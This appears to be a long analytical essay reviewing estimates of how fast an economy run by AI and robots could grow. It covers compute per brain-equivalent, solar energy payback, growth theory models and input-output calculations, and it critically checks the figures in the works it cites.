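A server with eight graphics processors costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power equipment. Binder assumes the server performs 30 PFLOP/s and draws 12 kilowatts. One gigawatt therefore runs about 83,000 servers, which cost $35 billion and together perform 2.5 million PFLOP/s.

To convert this into a number of workers, Binder uses an estimate from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report on the brain's computing power, published for the same foundation, then named Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith's central estimate is that 1 PFLOP/s is enough to match a human brain. By that estimate, one gigawatt of servers runs the equivalent of 2.5 million brains day and night. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so the servers could do the thinking of about 11 million full-time workers. The hardware would cost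 about $3,200 per worker, and electricity at $60 a megawatt-hour would add $48 per worker each year.

Two of these inputs look optimistic. Eight H100 chips at 2 PFLOP/s each would give 16 PFLOP/s, not the assumed 30. Nvidia advertises a rate nearly twice as high per chip, but it depends on skipping half the multiplications, which developers seldom do. The assumed cost of $35 billion is well below the $50 billion to $60 billion that Nvidia's chief executive gave for a one-gigawatt site. With 16 PFLOP/s per server and a $50 billion site, one gigawatt would power computing equivalent to the thinking of 5.8 million workers, at about $8,600 per worker, which is still far less than a year's wages in a rich country.

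### How much computing matches a brain

Estimates for the brain are much more uncertain. Carlsmith's main method was to count the signals that pass between brain cells. The brain has roughly 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, the junctions between cells, and each carries a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. Carlsmith thought a computer might need between 1 and 100 operations to imitate the effect of each signal. Multiplying the low figures gives 0.01 PFLOP/s, and multiplying the high ones gives 100 PFLOP/s. The table applies this range to Binder's servers.

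| Computing that matches one brain | Workers' thinking per gigawatt | Hardware per worker | Power per brain-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 PFLOP/s | 1.1 billion | $32 | 4 watts |
| 0.1 PFLOP/s | 110 million | $320 | 40 watts |
| 1 PFLOP/s | 11 million | $3,200 | 400 watts |
| 10 PFLOP/s | 1.1 million | $32,000 | 4 kilowatts |
| 100 PFLOP/s | 110,000 | $320,000 | 40 kilowatts |

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, a figure mentioned in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. On the central estimate, today's servers need 20 times as much power as a brain to do the same number of operations, and at the top of the range they need 2,000 times as much. At that upper figure, hardware that cost $320,000 and lasted five years would cost about as much per year as an American worker, so an AI-run organisation would have good reason to keep hiring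 people. In the table's other cases, machine thinking is much cheaper.

Physics alone gives only a very loose upper limit. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes a minimum amount of energy, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 billion trillion bits a second, nearly seven million times Carlsmith's central estimate.

### Why equal operations do not mean equal ability

On Carlsmith's central estimate, the 30 million PFLOP/s of AI chips sold by January 2026 could do the thinking of about 130 million full-time workers, yet AI systems have replaced far fewer. Much of the capacity goes to other uses, such as training new models. Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so they rarely reach their rated speed.

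Software is probably the main reason. Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough with the right programs, and he warned that those programs might be very hard to create. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, acknowledges that current systems are "not close to AGI", by which he means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. He has tried to automate his own job and failed. On narrow tasks, machines can need far fewer operations than a brain. A pocket calculator, for example, does arithmetic better than any brain with a tiny fraction of the operations. A count of operations therefore shows how many workers the hardware could support if somebody wrote software as capable as a person, but it is a poor guide to how many it supports now.

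### Adding a million robots

Binder assumes that a mass-produced robot costs $30,000 and draws 1 kilowatt, so a million of them cost $30 billion and use one more gigawatt. A robot that worked around the clock at human speed would do the work of 4.4 full-time workers. Binder calculates that it would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour.

The robots would also need some of the computing, because in Binder's model their bodies carry no processors and a data centre does their processing. If each robot needs one brain-equivalent continuously, a million robots take up 40 per cent of the first gigawatt.

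| | Power | Cost | Full-time workers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers directing the robots | 0.4 GW | $14 billion | (counted with the robots) |
| A million robots | 1.0 GW | $30 billion | 4.4 million manual workers |
| Remaining servers | 0.6 GW | $21 billion | 6.6 million office workers |
| Total | 2.0 GW | $65 billion | 11 million |

The balance between the cost of servers and the cost of robot bodies depends heavily on where in Carlsmith's range the true figure lies. If a brain-equivalent takes 100 PFLOP/s, directing a million robots requires 40 gigawatts of servers at a cost of $1.4 trillion, and the robots' bodies become a minor expense. If it takes 0.01 PFLOP/s, the servers require only 4 megawatts.

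Two gigawatts is less than a thousandth of the world's average electricity generation, so electricity supply would not prevent anyone from assembling this workforce. The robots are much harder to get, because nobody yet sells a machine as cheap, durable and skilful as the one in the budget. Such robots would also stop if they lost contact with the data centre, so whoever controlled the servers or the network would also control the physical work.

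### How energy payback limits growth

An organisation that wanted to keep doubling would need its power supply to double too, and building power plants takes energy. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, so that its energy payback time is ten days. If the owner puts all the output into making more panels, the stock can grow by at most a tenth of its size each day. In general, the growth rate cannot exceed one divided by the payback time.

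The shortest possible doubling time is therefore 0.69 times the payback time, or about a week in this example. It is shorter than the payback time because new panels start to power the production of more panels as soon as they are in the sun, much as the lunar factories proposed in 1980 would have multiplied faster by cooperating. The limit applies to any economy that runs on these panels, because everything else it makes also takes energy.

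Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate the energy used to build them, so solar capacity can double at most once every eight months, even if all the electricity goes into building more. Some published payback times are much shorter because researchers often credit a panel with all the fuel that a conventional power station would have burned to make the same electricity. An economy running on solar power has no such fuel to use, so Binder counts only the electricity delivered. However, many of his figures for the energy needed to make materials come from a database that counts the fuel used to generate electricity, which probably makes his payback times slightly too long.

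### A solar system that lasts one year

Most of the material in a modern panel helps it survive 25 years outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, nearly all the panels are new, so durability is worth much less. Binder therefore designed a complete power system to last one year and made every part as light as he could. Most materials take a broadly similar amount of energy per kilogram to produce, so using less material is the surest way to save energy.

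His panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which a machine unrolls across the ground and fixes with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams a square metre, about a hundredth of the weight of a glass panel. It contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly. The upper layer captures visible light and the lower one captures the near-infrared light that passes through. These layers account for only 7 per cent of the energy needed to make the panel. The plastic accounts for nearly half, and the aluminium oxide coatings that keep water out account for 29 per cent.

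At a sunny site, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night. Binder expects a solar panel to convert a quarter of that and then lose a fifth of the result to dust, heat and other causes, leaving 40 watts. Making a square metre of panel takes 4.1 megajoules, which it generates in a little over a day.

Moving the power takes more energy than capturing it. In each hectare, copper cables carry the current to a central converter that raises the voltage. A 500,000-volt direct-current line then carries the power on aluminium wires between steel towers. A higher voltage would allow thinner wires but require taller towers, and 500,000 volts roughly balances the two. Over 1,000 kilometres, the line needs about 16 kilograms of material per kilowatt carried, around four times the weight of the panels.

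Binder chose iron-air batteries to supply power at night. They turn iron ore into metallic iron as they charge and let it rust as they discharge. The ore costs almost nothing to obtain. Lithium-ion batteries would need about ten times as much material for the same storage, but they return 85 to 90 per cent of the electricity put into them, compared with about 55 per cent for Binder's iron-air battery. The system needs about a third more panels to make up for the losses. Its batteries hold roughly one night's supply, so a week of thick cloud would leave it short.

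The table shows how many days of the whole system's output it takes to build each part, rounded to a tenth of a day.

| | No long line | 1,000 km line | 3,000 km line | 1,000 km line, theoretical minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panels | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Cables, converters and line | 0.8 | 6.6 | 23.8 | 2.3 |
| Batteries | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Whole system | 4.3 | 10.4 | 28.4 | 3.4 |

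Leaving out the batteries would raise the payback time to 12.3 days at 1,000 kilometres. The line would have to carry the whole midday peak and then stand idle at night, so it would need about 2.5 times as much aluminium for the same average power.

The last column uses the thermodynamic minimum energy needed to turn raw materials into each finished material. This minimum is not a realistic target. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice their minimum, and that ratio has barely changed in decades.

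### Adding factories and delays

The payback time of 10.4 days leaves out the energy needed to build the factories. Binder gives the example of an aluminium smelting cell. Producing its steel, carbon and other materials takes about 2.6 terajoules (a terajoule is a million megajoules). The cell makes 810 tonnes of aluminium a year, and making that much takes about 62 terajoules. After 16 days, the energy used to make the metal equals the energy used to make the cell.

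A smelter that runs for decades makes so much metal that the energy used to build it adds little to the energy per tonne. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, most smelters are only a few weeks old and have made little metal, so their construction adds more energy per tonne. Faster growth therefore raises the energy needed to build factories, which slows growth.

Binder repeated the calculation for 36 processes. If *g* is the growth rate per day, the factories add 154*g* days to the payback time, and the limit on growth becomes

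*g* × (10.4 + 154*g*) = 1

The solution is about 0.054, so the system grows by about 5.4 per cent a day and doubles in 13 days. It would double in about seven days if the factories took no energy to build. Binder then added the time needed to process materials and build the plants. Energy put into a factory produces nothing until the factory is finished, so the shortest doubling time rises to 16 days.

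Binder assumes extremely short construction times of two to three weeks for most plants and up to five for the hottest, which have to warm up slowly so that their linings do not crack. If every plant took eight months, as Tesla's Shanghai factory did, his method would give a doubling time of about 40 days, and if every plant took two years, about 80 days. In a separate test, Binder left short delays out of the calculation but assumed that factories need as much equipment as they do today, and the doubling time came to 32 days. The doubling time is therefore sensitive to construction, but it stays well below the eight-month limit for today's panels.

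These figures cover only the power system and the factories that make it. Robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains, and Binder thinks they could slow growth more, although he found them harder to analyse from first principles. With current production methods, he expects a fully electrified economy to take closer to two years than one to double.

### Minerals, land and heat

Growth at this pace would soon meet other limits. People now use about 20 terawatts of energy in all forms, including about 3.7 terawatts of electricity. The table shows how large Binder's system could become before it used up the known reserves of each element, based on his list of materials.

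| Element | Main use in the design | Size at which reserves run out |
|---|---|---|
| Caesium | Perovskite layers | 60 terawatts |
| Iodine | Perovskite layers | 70 terawatts |
| Tin | Solar cells | 480 terawatts |
| Nickel | Mostly batteries | 540 terawatts |
| Copper | Cables and converters | 1,100 terawatts |

Reserves are deposits that companies can mine profitably now, so they grow when prices rise or methods improve. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it would cost more. Caesium is scarcer, but only the perovskite needs it, and Binder thinks other recipes should work without it.

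Binder also writes that copper would run short only after panels had covered most of the world's land, but he seems to be counting undiscovered deposits. The 1.5 billion tonnes of copper resources he lists would run out at about 1,700 terawatts, when panels covered less than a third of the land. Engineers could often use aluminium instead. It is far more abundant, and an aluminium cable is thicker than a copper one of the same capacity but weighs about half as much.

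The table counts only the material in the system at one time. Since the panels last a year, the factories would have to recover almost all the scarce elements from old film or mine a new supply every year. The film in a 100-terawatt system would also contain about 6 million tonnes of lead, much of it in thin plastic on open ground.

At 40 watts per square metre, replacing all of today's electricity would take about 92,500 square kilometres of panels, roughly the area of Portugal, not counting losses in batteries and power lines. A 100-terawatt system would take 2.5 million square kilometres, a little more than the area of Algeria. Covering all the land on Earth would give about 6,000 terawatts, but only if places like Siberia were as sunny as a desert, and it would leave no room for farms, forests or cities.

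Heat would cause serious trouble earlier. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the planet can shed more heat only by becoming warmer. About 500 terawatts of extra heat, spread over the Earth's surface, comes to 1 watt per square metre. That is a little under a third of the warming effect of the greenhouse gases people have added to the air, and it would eventually raise the average temperature by somewhat less than 1 °C.

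Nuclear power adds all its heat to the planet, whereas a solar panel adds heat only to the extent that it absorbs more sunlight than the ground beneath it would have. The difference is small over dark forest. Over pale sand that reflects 35 per cent of the light, a panel that reflects 10 per cent would absorb about 50 more watts per square metre, which exceeds the 40 watts of electricity it supplies. This makes bright deserts a poor choice, even though they are sunny and mostly empty.

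If electricity generation doubled every 16 days, it would grow from 3.7 to nearly 500 terawatts in less than four months, and solar panels would cover all of Earth's land in under six months. An organisation could therefore sustain Binder's fastest growth rate on Earth for only a few months. If generation doubled every year instead, it would take about seven years to approach 500 terawatts.

### How far to trust the design

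The growth rate cannot exceed one divided by the energy payback time, because energy is conserved. Thermodynamics sets the minimum energy for making each material, and existing factories show how much energy today's processes use. Sunlight can drive very fast growth. Some single-celled algae double every few hours in good conditions, though they can't supply electricity.

The design is much less certain. Binder developed it with the help of the AI model Claude Opus 4.7, and used Claude Opus 4.8 to work out the lightest plant for each process and how long it would take to build. Nobody has built the system. Binder warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously, but he considers a payback time of around ten days fairly robust because the energy is spread over many materials, so a mistake about one would barely change the total. This holds if the mistakes are independent, but they would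 add up if the AI model was consistently too optimistic about how light or simple a plant could be.

Binder compared his ten most important plants with today's industries. For most of them, he assumed equipment one to six times lighter than what is used now. He assumed heavier equipment for two, and the fleet that delivers the parts was 19 times lighter because he expects it to run around the clock.

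The design relies on double-layer perovskite cells, the main technology in it that industry has not yet deployed at scale. Laboratory cells of this kind have converted 28 per cent of sunlight, so 25 per cent for a whole panel is ambitious but not absurd. Moisture damages perovskite, and Binder's film would have to survive a year of rain, wind and sun with very little protection. Even if the film lasted only two months, replacing it would take just 3 per cent of the system's output, so a short life would be a manageable problem. The battery's catalyst is also unproven, having lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. A simpler catalyst would lower the battery's efficiency from 55 to about 50 per cent.

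Disposable equipment would also make an AI-run organisation more fragile. With ordinary panels, it could lose its factories and still have power for decades, but with Binder's panels it would lose most of its power within about a year unless it kept the whole supply chain running. A self-sufficient AI population might therefore prefer durable panels once it no longer needed to grow quickly.

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a forum post sharing Forethought's interview with Binder, Grilo (2026) objects that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but shows "very little about its likelihood". That fairly describes the energy calculation, which gives the fastest growth that physics and a particular design would allow if somebody had abundant robot labour and put all the energy into expansion. Binder expects somebody to attempt this for political reasons, arguing that if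 one country refused to build the robots, a rival that accepted them would soon have a far larger industrial base.

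## Growth theory: when production can expand without workers

An economy could approach the physical limits on growth only by putting most of its output into expansion, which no modern economy does. Binder notes that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless without people to staff them. Growth theory, the branch of economics that studies why output rises over time, explains how a fixed workforce limits production and what would change if machines could do the workers' jobs.

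### Diminishing returns and compound growth

A bakery with ten bakers and one oven will make more bread if it buys a second oven, but a twentieth oven would stand idle. Economists call this diminishing returns. In a standard model, workers earn two-thirds of all income and the owners of capital (machines and buildings) earn the rest. Doubling the capital without adding workers then raises output by only 26 per cent, and doubling output takes eight times as much capital.

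The simplest equation for the growth of capital is

growth rate = share of output reinvested × output per unit of capital – depreciation

According to Forethought, American manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, or 48 cents for each dollar of capital. Suppose that depreciation, the share of capital that wears out each year, is 8 per cent and that owners reinvest half of the output. Capital then grows by 0.5 × 0.48 − 0.08 = 0.16, or 16 per cent a year.

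With a fixed workforce, growth soon slows because each new machine adds less output than the last. In the standard model, growth stops when output per dollar of capital falls to 16 cents, because investing half of that only just covers depreciation. By then the economy has about five times as much capital as it started with but only 73 per cent more output.

If machines can do all the work, a new factory needs no human workers. Output per dollar of capital stays at 48 cents, so growth of 16 per cent can continue year after year. The growth rate then depends heavily on the share of output reinvested.

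| Share of output reinvested | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 1.6% | 43 years |
| Half | 16% | 4.3 years |
| Four-fifths | 30% | 2.3 years |
| All | 40% | 1.7 years |

These figures only illustrate the equation. A serious estimate has to include the robots and every industry that supplies the factories, as input-output calculations do.

The equation also assumes that technology does not improve. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, consider a fully automated economy in which it does. If output per dollar of capital rose by 2 per cent a year, it would reach 96 cents after 35 years, and an economy that reinvested half its output would be growing by 40 per cent a year instead of 16. If AI also did all the research, output in their model would become infinite within a finite time. No physical economy could do that, so some limit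 outside the model would have to slow growth before then.

### Solar panels that make solar panels

*Climbing the Energy Ladder* (Lemoine, 2025) applies similar reasoning to energy. In this model, digging more coal takes more miners, so coal lets output keep up with population but cannot make people richer without new technology. Solar panels could do more, because a factory can turn energy and minerals into panels that supply energy for years with hardly any labour. If panel makers can easily use energy in place of labour, and each panel supplies enough energy, energy production grows at a steady rate without new inventions.

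Few factories today can replace a technician with more electricity. Robots would make that easier, so Lemoine also models an economy in which robots and energy produce both solar panels and more robots. Because the robots need power from the panels and new panels need robots to build them, neither can keep growing faster than the other, and the two settle at the same growth rate. That rate is positive if the economy can build panels and robots faster than they wear out, a condition closely related to energy payback.

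Output per person in this economy grows much more slowly than energy, because human workers still make the final goods. If energy accounted for 5 per cent of the cost of those goods and labour for 60 per cent, energy per person would have to grow by 13 per cent a year to raise output per person by 1 per cent. In Lemoine's simulation without robots, the number of panels per person rises rapidly, but output per person rises by only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent a year. Cheap energy would not cause an industrial explosion unless machines could also do most of the work that uses the energy.

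### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In a Forethought note on the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect machines to take over that work in three stages. AI systems first direct human workers, then robots replace the workers, and eventually very small machines replace the robots.

The first stage could raise physical output about tenfold, on their estimate, which multiplies three gains.

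| Source of the gain | Increase in physical output |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2-fold |
| Better-run organisations | about 3-fold |
| More manual workers | about 2-fold |
| All three | about 10-fold |

The first gain comes from bringing ordinary workers up to the level of the best. Labourers in the United States earn $13 to $26 an hour, and studies within firms find that the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The second comes from making the average firm more productive. There is evidence that top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, and AI systems could close some of that gap by planning production and coordinating people on complicated projects. The third comes from more people doing manual work, assuming that many who lose office jobs to AI will take it up.

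All three estimated gains look somewhat high. Most people in poor countries already do manual work, so the world could not easily double its manual workforce. In the standard model, doubling the number of workers without adding equipment raises output by only 59 per cent, because diminishing returns apply to workers as well as machines. Top firms also tend to have better machines and products, which spoken instructions through a headset cannot supply. But if each gain were only half as large, output would still rise 4.5-fold, more than most countries achieve in a generation.

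Having AI direct human workers would raise output once, but human strength and speed would then limit further gains. It would matter for later growth mainly because it would leave more to invest. If output rose tenfold and people doubled their consumption, over 80 per cent of output would remain for building robots and factories.

In the second stage, robots do the physical work, including making more robots. The world's robot population most recently took six years to double. To estimate how much faster it could grow, Forethought imagines a humanoid that works day and night and matches a very good human worker. It does $240,000 worth of work a year and costs $100,000 to make, so it pays for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because the owner normally spreads that cost over about ten years. If the robot population doubled every year, makers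 would have to build a new set of factories each year, and the factory cost per robot would be ten times as high. Allowing for this raises the doubling time to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour in design and management might bring it back down to about one year.

The third stage is nanotechnology, machines that build things on an atomic scale. Small objects are generally quicker to make than large ones, and some bacteria double in hours. But bacteria cannot build a power station, so Davidson and Hadshar also consider animals with brains, such as rats, which can double in number in about six weeks. They think robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks. This stage is much more speculative than the others, since nobody has built such machines.

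### Learning by doing

Manufacturers usually find cheaper methods as they make more of a product. If robots became twice as easy to make, the robot population could grow about twice as fast. Forethought expects robots to become twice as easy to make after every one to five doublings of their population, based on how quickly costs have fallen elsewhere. Costs have halved after 1 to 2.5 doublings of production in hardware industries, and after about three in the economy as a whole. The investment firm ARK Invest estimates one doubling for robots, but it has not published its data.

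Suppose that a robot population initially doubles in a year, and that learning halves costs, and so doubles the growth rate, after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take a year each, the next three six months each, and the three after that three months each. The population would grow 512-fold in five and a quarter years, compared with nine years without learning. If costs halved only after every five doublings, it would take seven years.

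Taken literally, the calculation gives an infinite number of robots after six years, so other limits must eventually take over. Forethought points out that factories or other equipment might become cheaper more slowly than robots, which would limit robot growth. Industries in the past also learned over years or decades, which gave engineers time to test changes and see what wore out. An industry that doubled every three months would gather plenty of data but have little time to find out whether a new gearbox lasts two years.

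### Tasks that machines cannot do

Economists who doubt that growth would explode usually argue that output is limited by the essential tasks that are hardest to improve. In 1967, William Baumol observed that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, because their products become cheap and people spend more of their income on services that are hard to speed up. Aghion and colleagues combine this observation with automation in a model where tasks are poor substitutes for one another. For example, a hospital with unlimited scans but no surgeons cannot operate on anyone, and each extra scan is worth less than the one before.

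In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. They eventually do almost every task, yet growth settles at an ordinary, steady rate and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the few things they do are scarce. Growth compounds without workers only if machines can do everything, or if automation advances fast enough relative to investment.

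*AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) supports this view with the history of computing. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Jones still thinks it quite possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth, though these weak links would slow the acceleration.

Restrepo (2025) argues in *We Won't be Missed* that no essential task would stay with people for ever. Suppose people alone could repair power lines while computers and robots did everything else. As the rest of the economy grew, repairs would become more and more valuable, until automating them was worth even a vast amount of computing. Machines therefore end up doing all the work that growth depends on, and output grows at the same rate as computing capacity. Some inessential work, perhaps in hospitality or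 the arts, may remain human because replacing people isn't worth the computing it would take.

The argument requires that every task can be done with a finite amount of computing. Restrepo includes physical work by treating computing and energy as one bundle of resources, which leaves out the difficulty of building good robot hands. He also finds that growth would not explode even if AI did all the research, but he takes the growth of computing capacity as given. If an economy reinvested its output in chip factories, faster growth in output would also speed up the growth of computing capacity, so an explosion remains possible.

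In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) drops the assumption that machines can eventually do every physical task. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that mathematics is fairly easy for computers, while movements that any child can make are hard for them. In Bara's model, workers would keep a lasting share of income if even one essential physical task remained impossible to automate. In a numerical example where physical work takes ten million times as much computing as mental work, machines take over the mental work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92.

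Those dates are unreliable because Bara seems to have mixed up two units. The paper puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²² operations per second, but the example treats that number as operations per year. With the units corrected, machines could take over the physical work after about six years. The example also has only 500,000 full-time workers. With 3.5 billion, the takeover would take about 50 years. The idea that physical work will take longer to automate is reasonable, but the example is too sensitive to its inputs to show how much longer.

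Growth could still be fast even if production continued to need people. In Bara's example, mental and physical work are equally important and can partly replace each other. If the number of workers stayed fixed while computing capacity grew by 22 per cent a year, output would still grow by about 10 per cent a year.

In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) explain why some tasks might stay human for a long time even if machines could do them. AI systems need data about a task to do it well, and most of that data comes from doing the task. Common tasks produce plenty of data, so machines improve at them quickly, while many rarer tasks remain cheaper to give to people. But when they let owners in the model reinvest in more capital, growth still explodes while wages stagnate. A few leftover human jobs would therefore be weak evidence that growth was about to level off.

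### If people must still do one task in 20

Binder answers the bottleneck objection by supposing that machines do 19 tasks out of 20. The people they replaced could then move to the last task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. He thinks somebody will probably have automated that task too by then.

The arithmetic is correct if every task starts with the same number of workers and every product needs a fixed amount of each task. If producers can partly replace the scarce task with others, the ceiling is higher. Economists measure how easily they can do so by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when one input cannot replace another at all. At an elasticity of one-half, the model of Aghion and colleagues would allow 400-fold growth.

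The reply also assumes that every displaced worker could do the remaining jobs and would be in the right place for them. If only some workers met both conditions, production would run short of workers much sooner.

| Displaced workers who can do the remaining jobs | Growth before workers run short |
|---|---|
| All | 20-fold |
| Half | 10.5-fold |
| A quarter | 5.8-fold |
| A tenth | 2.9-fold |
| None | None |

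Restrepo's model covers the same range, from a single skill that fits every job to separate skills that each fit only one. Real skills lie in between. An accountant could learn to unpack crates in a day but would need years to learn to repair a lithography machine. If output doubled every year, growing 20-fold in a little over four years, the number of people in the remaining jobs would have to double every year too. AI instruction might shorten the training, as in the first stage of the industrial explosion, but trainees would still have to practise on real equipment.

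Displaced workers may also live far from the new factories, which owners might build in deserts with cheap solar power or in countries with few people. Remote control would help with some jobs. Binder notes, in a different context, that people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. For other jobs, workers would have to move, and governments would have to let them in.

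Binder's reply therefore works best when the remaining jobs are common and easy to learn, and works badly when they belong to a few thousand specialists who could halt much of the economy by refusing to work. Restrepo expects people whose tasks machines cannot yet do to earn large premiums for a time. Their employers would then have a strong reason to automate those tasks next.

### Who pays for the machines

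Building all these machines requires somebody to save part of their income and invest it. Some of that money now comes from wages, as when a pension fund lends workers' retirement savings to a company that builds data centres. If automation cuts wages, it may also cut the savings that pay for more automation. The economists Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff described this risk in 2012.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) works out when automation can pay for itself. It treats AI systems and robots as "artificial labour", which does the work of employees but earns income for its owners, as a machine does. Breakaway occurs when savings from the income earned by capital and artificial labour cover all the investment needed to keep automating.

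Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers earn 60 and owners 40. Workers save 10 per cent of their income and owners save 30 per cent, so workers provide 6 units for investment and owners 12. If further automation costs 15 units a year, the owners cannot pay for it alone. If automation then shifts income so that owners earn 52 units, they save 15.6 and no longer need the workers' savings, even if total output has fallen to 96.

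The fall in output illustrates one of Edhan and Hellman's main results, that automation can bring breakaway closer while making the economy less productive, as long as it moves enough income to people who save more of it. Breakaway also doesn't require workers to become poor, because wages can rise at the same time if AI complements human work strongly enough.

Even after breakaway, the economy would depend on workers' savings again if each further step in automation raised the cost of investment faster than it raised the owners' savings.

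### Who buys the output

A common objection to the idea of growth without workers is that machines don't buy anything. Workers spend most of what they earn, so if automation removed their wages, firms would lose their customers and have no reason to expand. This could well happen for a time. Car makers that replaced their staff with robots would not order more if sales then collapsed, and a slump might begin long before other buyers appeared.

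In the longer run, households are only one source of demand. A mine can sell ore to a steelworks, which sells steel to a robot factory, which sells robots to the mine. In the growth equation, output grows fastest when all of it is reinvested, although this leaves nothing to consume. Binder expects the companies and countries that control the machines to reinvest most of what they produce because they will fear falling behind their rivals. A government that wants more drones than its neighbour is another source of demand.

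Owners would probably consume some of the output too, but the economy could still grow. Binder calculates that an automated economy could double every 20 months while reinvesting only half its output, with consumption doubling at the same pace. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) includes a case in which automation raises output, total consumption and the capital stock together. That case assumes that automation greatly increases productivity and makes little existing equipment obsolete. Even when total consumption rises, consumption can fall for the workers whom machines replace.

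The objection is therefore stronger as a warning about a slump than as a reason to think growth would be impossible. Whether displaced workers could still buy anything would depend on what they owned and what governments or owners chose to give them.

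## Input-output calculations of how fast an automated economy could grow

The growth equation for American manufacturing treated all machines as one kind of capital and left out the mines, steelworks and power stations that supply the factories. Some of those suppliers would be much harder to expand than others. An input-output table includes them all because it records what each industry buys from the others.

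The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and according to Binder he came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how quickly industry could return to making weapons. Every five years the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into tables. That takes years, so the latest detailed set describes 2017. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns.

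### An economy with two industries

Suppose an economy makes only machines and energy. Making a machine uses 0.2 units of energy. One machine can make one new machine a year, and three machines can supply one unit of energy a year. Nothing wears out, and nobody consumes anything.

If the economy has 160 machines, it can use 100 of them to make 100 new machines a year. They need 20 units of energy, which the other 60 machines supply exactly. The growth rate is 100 divided by 160, or

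1 / (0.2 × 3 + 1) = 0.625

The growth rate is 62.5 per cent a year. New machines start work as soon as they are finished, so growth compounds continuously and the doubling time is 0.69 divided by 0.625, or 1.1 years. No other split can sustain faster growth, because with more machine-makers some would stand idle for lack of energy, and with fewer some energy would be wasted.

The Von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output. John von Neumann showed how to calculate it for any number of industries. If a unit of energy needed six machines instead of three, the economy would need 220 machines to make 100 new ones a year, and would take 1.5 years to double.

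For a real economy the same bookkeeping becomes

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists the yearly output of every industry. *A* gives the materials each industry uses up per unit of output, *D* the equipment it wears out, and *B* the equipment and buildings it must own. In the equation, output must cover materials, replacements and enough new equipment for growth at the rate *g*. In the example, *A* contains the 0.2, *B* contains the 3 and the 1, and *D* is zero. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result in matrix algebra, guarantees that only one value of *g* lets all the industries grow in step.

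### An automated United States

In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder solved this equation for 398 American industries. He added a robot-making industry and a data-centre industry, whose output replaces every worker. For each dollar a year that an industry used to spend on wages, it needs about 5 cents' worth of data-centre equipment. For each dollar a year that went to manual workers, it also needs about 10 cents' worth of robots. These figures are based on a $30,000 robot that does the work of about four people, and on Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power. Binder kept everything else as it was in 2017.

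The result depends on how many hours the plants run, since many American factories work a single shift.

| How plants run | Growth rate, free labour | Growth rate, central costs | Growth rate, tenfold costs | Doubling time, central costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.2 years |
| At full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 1.0 years |
| Round the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.9 years |
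| Every hour of the year, with no stops | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.55 years |

The rates are continuous, so after a year an economy growing at 0.56 is 1.75 times as large, and one growing at 0.79 is 2.2 times as large. Binder expects robot-run plants to fall between the last two rows, because machines would still have to cool down and cutting tools would still wear out.

Binder's table shows the growth rate falling by about two-fifths if robots and chips cost ten times as much, although he wrote in his later summary for general readers that such a rise "would not impact the growth rate significantly". The economy would still double in about two years at most, but the test stops at ten times the central computing requirement, and Carlsmith's range extends to a hundred times.

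In an economy growing this fast, construction would rise from 4.7 per cent of output today to 19.5 per cent, and machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent. Robot makers would account for only 1.4 per cent and data centres for 0.5 per cent. Because most of the effort would go into ordinary heavy industry, the price of robots matters less than one might expect.

Binder repeated the calculation for 18 rich countries, assuming free labour and using coarser data. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose figures he distrusts, the average doubling time is 1.3 years, ranging from 1.0 in France to 1.8 in Germany. French and German factories use much the same technology, so part of that spread probably comes from how each country values its buildings and machines. He could not find reliable data for China, but he expects somewhat faster growth there because Chinese industry uses more labour and less equipment.

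### Ore, oil and building time

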